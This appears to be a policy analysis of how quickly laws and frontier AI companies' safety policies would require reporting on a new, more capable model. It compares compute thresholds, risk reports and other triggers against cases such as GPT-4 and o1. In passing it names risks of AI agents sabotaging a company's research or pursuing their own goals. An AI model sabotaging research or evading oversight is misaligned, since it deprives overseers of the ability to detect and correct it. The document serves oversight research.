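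Wilson Sonsini expects most provisions of the Illinois act to take effect on 1 January 2027, while Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* emphasises that many obligations begin in 2028. The act gives a 2028 date for the framework and yearly audits but no separate date for summaries, release reports or incident reports, so those presumably start in 2027. If so, Illinois would for a year require summaries of risk assessments without requiring the framework that explains when a company makes them, although companies already covered by SB 53 should have a framework anyway.

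Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks, release reports and summaries. After each audit, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit. A yearly audit is far too slow to warn overseers about a jump in capabilities, but the auditor can see unredacted material, so it might notice that staff had used a new model for months before anyone assessed it.

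### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Of the laws discussed here, only the EU's AI Act requires notice of a large training run. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or of learning that the model will reach it.

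Companies usually know before a training run begins how much compute it will use, so under its 2025 guidelines the Commission expects them to estimate the compute in advance. A notice may therefore arrive months before anyone can test the finished model.

Developers may not have to send another notice when they improve a model, because the guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the original model's life cycle. If a company trained a reasoning model from its own base model, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3's base model into R1, the Commission would have received its only compute notice before the reasoning training began.

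The Act is also unclear about how far it covers models that stay inside a company. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages that guide interpretation, exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, as long as the models don't affect people's rights. A company might argue that this exemption covers an unreleased model that helps with its research. The argument is weaker if the company intends to sell the model later, or if the research is essential to its products.

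The EU's more detailed deadlines are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the Act, whose obligations for general-purpose models were in force by September 2025. The Act as adopted allows the Commission to fine developers of these models from 2 August 2026. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the two-week notice still applies to the company.

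Before releasing a model with systemic risk in the EU, a company that has signed the code must send the Commission's AI Office a model report. It describes the model, the risks the company identified and what the company did about them. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late.

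A signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The company decides this itself, though the code gives examples of such reasons, such as a large change in capability. For its most capable models on the market, the company must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

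All of these reports depend on a model being on the market or about to enter it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says that a company carries out the code's full risk assessment before major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update.

The code does require testing before that. Signatories must run lighter evaluations, such as automated benchmarks, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points, which it can define by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, or the tools a model can use. It must describe and justify them in its framework, which goes to the AI Office. But at a trigger point the company only has to run the test, not send anyone the result, so the AI Office could know when a company planned to test its new model and still not learn the result until release.

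The company must also estimate in its framework when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. This estimate could be the most useful early warning in the code, because it comes from people who know what the company is training. It can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. Its value depends on how often the company revises it, but companies have to review their frameworks only about once a year unless something significant changes.

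The code sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for the first report of a serious incident, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. BCLP, a law firm, gives the two shortest deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If an AI agent broke into a European health service's portal and the breach counted as serious, the government would hear within days, whereas Australia waited at least nine weeks.

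### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The United States nearly adopted a federal version of the EU's notice. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter on large computing clusters and on any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that was under way or planned for the next six months. Each notification would have been due 15 days after the quarter ended. The bureau would then have sent questions on matters such as safety tests and the security of the model's parameters, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

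The six-month window would have done more to prevent surprises than the quarterly interval. A company that planned a run just after a quarter began would have had to report it within about three and a half months, so any run planned further ahead than that would have appeared in a notification before it started. But if a company decided on a 90-day run and began it on the first day of a quarter, the notification would have been due about two weeks after the run ended. If the run took six weeks, the finished model would have gone unreported for about nine weeks. Post-training runs below the threshold might never have appeared in a notification.

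The proposal relied on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

### Bills before Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI.

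*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It has no binding federal safety standards, and independent organisations would do the evaluations. The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would therefore learn of every such model by the time its developer sought to release it, but not necessarily while only the developer's staff were using it.

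The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. In principle, the government would know about a new model before the company's staff began using it. The regulator could also require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to stay within them. Enforcing these limits would require frequent measurements on a consistent scale.

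Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 4.3 months, it will grow about 18-fold during the delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but until the other provisions took effect, the Secretary might have to learn of the model from another source.

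For now, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a September 2026 agreement in which six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor inside a company could learn about an unreleased model much sooner than a regulator, but whether the government would hear about it depends on what auditors must report.

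### How long a stronger model could go unreported

Suppose a company finishes a model much more capable than anything it has released, and lets only its own staff use it. The table shows the longest the company could wait before each rule required a report on that model, assuming the model is above the rule's compute threshold and the company follows the rule's text. For the quarterly summaries, the wait is counted from when staff start using the model, because those rules cover only the risks of internal use.

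| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What makes a report due | Deadline and recipient | Longest time unreported | Left to the developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute notice | In force | Model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or developer learns that it will | 2 weeks, European Commission | 2 weeks for a new main run; no limit for later training of the same model | Whether a model is purely internal |
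| EU code, model report | In force for signatories | Release in the EU | By release, AI Office; then at least every 6 months for the most capable models on the market | No limit | Test dates; whether the safety case still holds |
| EU code, incidents | In force for signatories | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, then every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | No limit | How serious the incident is |
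| SB 53, release report | In force | Release of a new or substantially modified model | By release, public | No limit | What counts as a substantial change |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | In force | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every 3 months, Office of Emergency Services | 3 months if assessed at once; otherwise no fixed limit | The schedule; when to assess; what "extensive" use means |
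| SB 53, incidents | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days, same office; 24 hours, suitable authority, if danger is imminent | No limit | Whether the model clearly increased catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, internal-use summary | From 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Every 3 months, state office | 3 months if assessed at once; otherwise no fixed limit | When to assess |
| SB 315, internal-use summary | From 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Every 3 months, state agency | 3 months if assessed at once; otherwise no fixed limit | When to assess; possibly the schedule |
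| RAISE Act and SB 315, release reports | From 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | By release, public | No limit | What counts as a substantial change |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, incidents | From 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | No limit | When a belief becomes reasonable |
| Commerce proposal of 2024 | Never in force | Run above 10²⁶ FLOP, current or planned within 6 months | Quarterly, Commerce Department | About 2 weeks after a 90-day run, 9 weeks after a six-week run | What counts as a plan |
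| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal or external deployment | Government tests before deployment | None once staff use the model | Unsettled |

The table lists "No limit" in the incident rows because a model may never cause an incident, and in the release rows because a company may hold back a model indefinitely. Competition makes that unlikely for most models, but every release rule in the table would have allowed the gap of about seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

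The three-month figure holds only if the company assesses a model on the day staff begin using it. If the assessment takes six weeks and finishes just after a summary is sent, the state learns about the model four and a half months after staff began using it. With yearly summaries, which California's wording might allow, that delay would grow to thirteen and a half months. The summaries could also omit a finished model that staff don't use, even though someone could steal it.

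The statutory interval of three months, or 13 weeks, is also close to the longest overseers can accept. With a one-month lag, the longest interval that keeps the time horizon within a factor of 2 of the last report is 14 weeks at the pace since 2023, and five weeks at twice that pace. New York's office could try to set a shorter interval in its regulations. California would have to change the law, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to shorten the schedule.

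## Company policies: from compute multiples to judgement

The laws leave much of the timing to the companies' own safety policies, the earliest of which set numerical triggers for testing. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

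These rules determined when a company tested a model, but not when outsiders heard about it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a "Capability Report" went first to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. The board saw it before the company deployed the model, and the public got key material with sensitive details removed.

### How to calculate effective compute

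Anthropic counts a new model as having K times the effective compute of an old one if it performs as well on relevant tasks as the old kind of model would with K times the training compute.

A developer can estimate K from training loss. It first trains a series of baseline models with different amounts of compute, C, and fits a curve such as

L = E + kC^(−γ),

where E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. It then measures the new model's loss and reads off how much compute a baseline model would have needed to match it. If the last model to have a full assessment had a loss of L₁ and the new one has a loss of L₂, then

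K = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/γ).

In the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, E is about 1.82, and γ is about 0.18 if the developer divides compute sensibly between parameters and data. Starting from a loss of 2.00, a twofold rise in effective compute lowers the loss to 1.98, a fourfold rise to 1.96 and a sixfold rise to 1.95. The three companies' rules therefore differed by a few hundredths of a unit of loss. An error of 0.01 in the measured loss would make a fourfold rise look like a 2.7-fold or sixfold one.

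Developers can measure loss on a fixed text more precisely than that, but they have to choose the text. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of data on subjects related to its dangerous-capability thresholds, such as programming and science, and called the method an open research question. Another mix could give a different K for the same model.

The measure has some advantages. It keeps rising when a company improves its methods without using more chips, so it could catch models that fall below the laws' fixed compute thresholds. Anthropic also compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed, so a company could not avoid testing by splitting a large upgrade into several small ones. And if a model was only just below a dangerous level, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold rise.

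But the definition covers only the model that comes out of the main run, so it misses most of what reinforcement learning adds. Anthropic had no good measure of these gains, so it counted months instead. By 2025 it required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation improvements had built up.

### Converting the multiples to months

If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a K-fold rise takes

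12 × ln K / ln G months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which compute and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If methods instead improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, effective compute grows 30-fold, though that guess includes some post-training gains. Doubling the ninefold pace would fit two years of growth into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

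| Rise that called for a test | Ninefold growth a year | 30-fold | 81-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI) | 3.8 months | 2.4 months | 1.9 months |
| 4-fold (Anthropic) | 7.6 months | 4.9 months | 3.8 months |
| 6-fold (Google DeepMind) | 9.8 months | 6.3 months | 4.9 months |

At the ninefold pace, Anthropic's six-month limit would usually have come before the fourfold rise. At twice that pace, the fourfold rise would have come first and required a test after 3.8 months. Unlike a fixed number of months, a compute multiple adjusts to the speed of progress without anyone rewriting the policy.

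These are averages over many models, and a single training run can differ greatly from them. If the chips and methods stay the same throughout, a run that ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last assessed model passes the fourfold mark a quarter of the way through. A run that ends with three times as much never reaches it.

Testing also takes time. Anthropic wanted to finish its tests and reach a decision within about a month, and its first policy included a safety buffer to cover that time. The tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the dangerous level even with six times as much effective compute. Since a test was due after every fourfold rise, effective compute could grow by another factor of 1.5 while the work was finished. That growth would take 2.2 months at the pace of ninefold a year, and 1.1 months at twice that pace.

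In practice, Anthropic could not establish the buffer. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one field to do this, and that its methods could not confidently predict how much further a model would have to scale. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

### Why Anthropic dropped the numbers

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and some had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company blamed the three-month cycle, which had made its teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and left little time to improve the methods.

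Anthropic had just missed a deadline, so it had an obvious interest in a longer one. Still, it named specific faults in its own tests, and its explanation is consistent with how long trials with human participants take. That explanation is a good argument against repeating a full assessment every three months, but a weak one against running automated tests that often. Anthropic's 2024 policy kept lighter preliminary tests but set no interval for them.

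By early 2026 it had also become harder to tell whether a model had reached a threshold. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out now took more subjective judgement than it would like. A precise rule about when to test is less useful if people can't agree on whether the model has reached the threshold.

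Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version had tied the tests to a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not.

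### Risk reports every three to six months

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has no compute multiple. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, describing its position on a *coverage date* at most 30 days before publication. The August report's coverage date was 15 July, so Anthropic had until 14 August to publish it. The next report is due between November 2026 and February 2027.

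Each report covers every model that is publicly available on the coverage date. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either because it might pursue its own goals in a high-stakes setting or because it could automate research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

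Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of *determining* that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds above.

| Event just after a coverage date | Longest wait for a risk report or separate analysis |
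|---|---|
| Anthropic releases a model it considers significantly more capable | None |
| Anthropic releases a model it considers a smaller improvement | 7 months, though a system card may come sooner |
| Staff start using a model, and Anthropic determines the same day that its risks are significantly greater | 30 days |
| Anthropic takes two months to reach that determination | 3 months |
| Anthropic never reaches it | No limit while the model stays internal |

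The seven months are the six-month interval plus the 30-day lag. That is long enough for the frontier time horizon to triple at the pace it has grown since 2023. If Anthropic always reported after three months, the longest wait would be four months.

The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. Scheduled reports are supposed to catch whatever a trigger misses, but here both depend on Anthropic deciding whether an internal model is much riskier than the last one. If it wrongly decides that the model is not, it doesn't have to produce a separate analysis and can also leave the model out of the next scheduled report. The policy sets no deadline for this decision, so a slow assessment delays publication as much as a slow report would.

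Skill at making weapons also does not trigger an analysis of an internal model. A model far better than its predecessors at designing biological weapons, but not at research or sabotage, would not require an analysis until its release, although somebody could steal it before then.

Anthropic has sometimes gone further than the policy appears to require. Its August report has a section on unreleased models, analyses Model 2 alongside the released Claude Mythos 5, and describes a review that Anthropic carries out before staff start using a model. The end of that review would be a natural starting point for the 30 days, because outsiders could then check whether the company had met its deadline.

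The policy provides some checks on the company's judgement. At least 200 employees must see the full report, and they can report a breach anonymously. An employee who knows that colleagues are using a stronger model is probably the most likely to notice if the report omits it. An outside firm reviews compliance with the procedures about once a year. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can also ask for an external review of any report.

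Outsiders may have little power to enforce these commitments. Anthropic deals with California's SB 53 in separate documents, so the state could probably penalise a missed 30-day deadline only if those documents repeat the commitment. Anthropic can also change the policy at any time, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. It did so four times between 24 February and 8 July 2026, a period shorter than the maximum interval between reports.

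### The acceleration threshold

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company can reach it in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, the pace of progress could double. For the second route, Anthropic must

1. observe or expect twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models;
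2. find it plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or more chips, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic has found the threshold hard to define and has revised it twice since February. In the July revision, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was helping a great deal but other sources of progress were slowing down, so that the overall pace stayed the same.

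The word "expect" matters because a doubling takes months to show up in test results, and by then the research behind it is over. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed in its IPO filings. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

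The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

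An expectation can give overseers earlier warning than a measurement, but they can't easily check it. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts were also among the material it kept out of METR's public assessment. Anthropic gave the warning in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss the threshold in its risk reports but sets no earlier deadline for announcing that the company has met it.

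Meeting Anthropic's formal threshold for a doubled pace of progress commits the company to more ambitious work on security, fuller logs of its AI development, and risk reports on how that work is going. It doesn't change how often the reports come, although at that pace overseers would need one at least every five weeks, rather than every 14, to stay within a factor of 2 of the frontier.

The threshold might bring faster outside checks. External review becomes compulsory when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers must get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. METR's reviews in 2026 took longer, coming ten to fourteen weeks after the reports. But the rule applies to models that have already crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its announcement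 on models it had not yet built. In November, Anthropic was still working out the implications.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also moved away from compute multiples, but without adopting a fixed schedule. OpenAI's April 2025 revision ties assessments mainly to deployment. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, new versions with unexpectedly large gains, and AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if those agents substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI decides what counts as substantial. It promises to publish results for major deployments.

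Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision replaced the sixfold rule with regular tests. Each test has an alert level, set low enough to warn the company if a model might become dangerous before the next round. If progress is faster than the company assumed, it can test more often or lower the alert level. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews, which it already did before public launches, to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

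Google DeepMind's rule is the closest of the three to the reasoning behind a safety buffer, because the interval and the alert level depend on each other. But it mainly protects the company from being surprised. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious, unaddressed risk, but it does not say within how many days. Of the three companies, only Anthropic has promised to publish on a fixed schedule.

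### Reports that don't depend on a launch

Anthropic deliberately publishes its risk reports separately from new models, unlike system cards. If a launch has to wait for a report, the people writing it are under pressure to finish quickly and to conclude that the model is safe. A report with its own schedule can't delay a product, so they have more freedom to describe weak evidence or unsolved problems. It can also cover risks that have nothing to do with customers, such as AI agents sabotaging the company's research. Anthropic wants risk reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months. It introduced the 30-day allowance so that staff would not have to rush to add last-minute developments.

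There isn't much evidence yet on whether this makes reports more candid. The August report didn't delay a launch, but its public version was vague about how close Anthropic was to doubling its pace. Companies have other reasons to be cautious about what they publish, including competition and, in Anthropic's case, an upcoming sale of shares.

Scheduled reports can also be late in covering the most important model. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. If Anthropic had published only half-yearly reports from that day, the public could have waited until late August for an account of the model. Anthropic instead published a system card in April, when it announced the model.

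The opposite problem arises when a company stops releasing its best models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause may well reduce the danger from customer misuse, but the company is still developing AI, and its chief executive considers a halt to development neither feasible nor desirable. If reports were required only at general release, overseers would learn nothing from them about Anthropic's newest models during the pause. They would have to rely on the scheduled reports and on Anthropic's determinations about its internal models.

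Overseers may also get help from outside evaluators embedded in the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and proposes that the law require them. An evaluator who can see which models staff are using doesn't have to wait for the company to decide that one of them is significantly riskier. Amodei also wants legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. Like the limits in the SAFE AI Act, these would require measurements far more often than every six months.

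## Testing triggers against past jumps

Companies now decide most of the timing themselves. A regulator who wanted a firmer rule would have to name the events that make a report due, and past advances give a rough test of which events to name. Six candidates are worth comparing:

1. The company starts a training run above a fixed amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. Effective compute reaches four times that of the last model the company fully assessed.
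3. A checkpoint scores higher than forecast, by more than the measurement error.
4. Staff start using a model substantially more capable than any the company has reported.
5. The company changes its post-training method, the model's tools or the computing time it allows per answer.
6. Measurements show that the pace of progress has risen.

Sixteen companies have already promised something close to checkpoint tests. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which the companies agreed to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", wording that lets them choose the dates.

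This section tests the triggers against GPT-4, OpenAI's first reasoning model o1, Claude Mythos Preview, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026. Of these, o1 needs the fullest account because it was the clearest jump in the public record and probably didn't come from a larger main training run.

### What changed with o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and published results for both it and the stronger o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to use a *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers. The model learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the first one failed. Its accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question.

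OpenAI gave few other details. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside reconstruction, argues that reinforcement learning made the model better at searching within its own chain of thought, without a separate program to search through possible lines of reasoning. Developers already knew how to use extra training compute to get better predictions, and with o1 they could also use extra compute while the model was answering to get better decisions.

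| Test, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science), all questions | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics only | 60% | 89% | 93% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology only | 62% | 66% | 69% |

The gains were uneven. Physics scores rose by 33 points and biology scores by 8, and on some language tasks people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o. An overseer who tracked only biology might not have noticed a jump.

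More computing time raised the scores further. On the mathematics test, o1 scored 83% when its answer was decided by a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring method chose the best of 1,000. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. That version scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, which is above the gold-medal threshold.

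The US government published its proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) one day before o1 came out. According to the notice, the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was above "all or virtually all models in use". OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, but the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the base model's compute. An extra 20% would bring a model to the threshold only if its base model had already used at least 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

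A rule based on effective compute could have missed o1 too, depending on how OpenAI measured it. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss on OpenAI's code, so the usual calculation from loss shows no increase in effective compute. But o1's gain on PhD-level science questions was equivalent to using about nine times as much training compute, well past a fourfold limit.

Both compute triggers would have been more likely to fire for GPT-4.5 than for o1. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, came from a much larger main training run, yet it scored lower than o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

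### The triggers applied to four events

In the table, "early" means before the public knew of the model or result. Nobody had rules like these in 2022, so the entries for GPT-4 are hypothetical.

| Trigger | GPT-4 | o1 | Claude Mythos Preview | ARC-AGI-3 rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run above a compute threshold | Yes at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 10 months early; no at 10²⁶ | Probably not at 10²⁶ | Probably, over 4 months early | No for better software; unknown for GPT-6 Astra |
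| Fourfold rise in effective compute | Almost certainly, 7 to 10 months early | No if measured by loss; yes if measured on science questions | Probably, about 3 months early | No for better software; unknown for GPT-6 Astra |
| Checkpoint score above forecast | Probably not | Yes in mathematics; date unknown | Yes on Anthropic's index, date unknown; no on outside estimates | Yes for GPT-6 Astra, if OpenAI ran the test; date unknown |
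| First internal use of a substantially more capable model | Yes, up to 7 months early; exact date unknown | Yes; date unknown | Yes, at least 6 weeks early | No for better software; probably for GPT-6 Astra, date unknown |
| Change in post-training, tools or computing time | Probably not | Yes; date unknown | Unknown | Yes for better software, with little or no warning |
| Rise in the pace of progress | No | Yes, but over 6 months late | Around the time of the announcement | No |

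GPT-4's main training run took 95 days and ended in August 2022, so it began around May. It used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, slightly more than three fourfold increases. GPT-3.5 came in between and accounts for part of that growth, but a rule that called for a test at each fourfold increase would almost certainly have triggered at least one during the run.

A forecast trigger probably would not have fired for GPT-4, because OpenAI had predicted the model's loss accurately. GPT-4 hardly surprised OpenAI, though it did surprise the public. Such a trigger therefore helps overseers only if the company shares its forecast with them beforehand, or if the trigger is based on the overseers' own forecast.

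For o1, nearly all the useful dates are missing. OpenAI hasn't said when it began the new kind of reinforcement learning or when staff first used the resulting model. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) lists o1-preview among the models METR examined before release, so at least one outside group knew of it early. A trigger based on the pace of progress would have come far too late, because the acceleration, about 8 ECI points a year, was slightly too small to confirm from six months of quarterly scores.

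The estimates for Claude Mythos Preview depend on a guess about its size. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts its training compute at around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. If the run lasted 90 days, it must have begun by late November 2025, because staff were using the model by 24 February. The last assessed model probably took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new run would probably have used four times as much by about day 36. However, 10²⁷ FLOP roughly matched the long-term trend in training compute, so overseers would have known that a large model was coming but had no reason to expect a jump.

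The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from better software and a better model, GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, better software alone greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. Only a trigger for changes in tools or computing time covers that kind of gain, and if outsiders find it, the developer learns of it when everyone else does and can't give any warning. OpenAI could have foreseen GPT-6 Astra's higher scores from its own tests, but it has not published when it ran them.

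First internal use is the only trigger that would probably have worked for all four new models. It doesn't depend on whether the company improved the model with more chips, better data or a new method. But it comes later than a compute notice, and it doesn't catch gains from somebody learning to use an old model better.

### False alarms

All four events are known jumps, so they can't show how often a trigger would fire for nothing. The record of ordinary releases can.

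Suppose developers had been required to report each new leading model that scored at least 4.2 points more on the ECI than the last *reported* model, the smallest difference that clearly exceeds the measurement error. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would have reported five models between September 2024 and June 2026: o1-mini, o1, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The frontier would never have been more than 3.9 points above the last reported model. Quarterly reporting would have produced eight reports between June 2024 and June 2026 and left a gap of up to 6.6 points.

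Five reports in 21 months is not many. But the calculation treats the whole industry as one developer. Separate companies that compared new models only with their own would have sent more reports in total. The count also depends on comparing each model with the last reported one. If the rule had compared each model with the previous record holder, only o1-mini and o1 would have required reports, and the frontier could have risen almost 20 points after o1 without another report.

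Checkpoint tests produce more false alarms because a developer runs many of them. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one per round is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developer repeats any test that gives a surprising result and reports only when both results agree, that chance falls to about 5%. Repetition reduces only random error, because a flawed test will give the same wrong answer twice.

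A trigger for every change in tools or computing time would produce the most false alarms, because companies adjust their software and token budgets constantly and many of these changes hardly affect a model's scores. A sensible rule would have the company run a quick standard test after each change and report only if the score rises by more than the test's margin of error.

A trigger based on the pace of progress risks relying on weak evidence. In 2024, METR suggested that the government ask companies for internal surveys on how much staff expected AI progress to speed up. But when METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report, it criticised the coarse questions and their framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The trigger needs to use test scores or records of how fast research is moving.

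### Cost and time

The Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 83 hours per quarter, or two weeks of one person's work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, still considered quarterly reporting unjustified and asked for annual reports instead.

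Two weeks of paperwork is trivial for companies that spend billions of dollars on chips. The tests cost much more, and a full assessment can take about a month. If a trigger required complete results immediately, the company would have to delay its work or rush the tests.

*Attaching requirements to model releases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same concern as Anthropic, that tying disclosure to a launch leads to rushed work. The post predicts that a trigger at internal deployment would make the rush worse, and it favors quarterly reports. Under its proposal, companies could wait a few months before disclosing details, unless progress had sped up massively. METR has since estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, which weakens the case for waiting that long.

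A two-stage report avoids most of the problem. The company sends a short notice within days, giving the model's name, the date staff began using it and any scores already available. It then sends the full evidence when the tests are finished. The Commerce Department's proposal would similarly have followed a brief notification with detailed questions. Companies would have had 14 days to fill gaps in their answers and seven days to clarify them.

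### How companies could avoid a trigger

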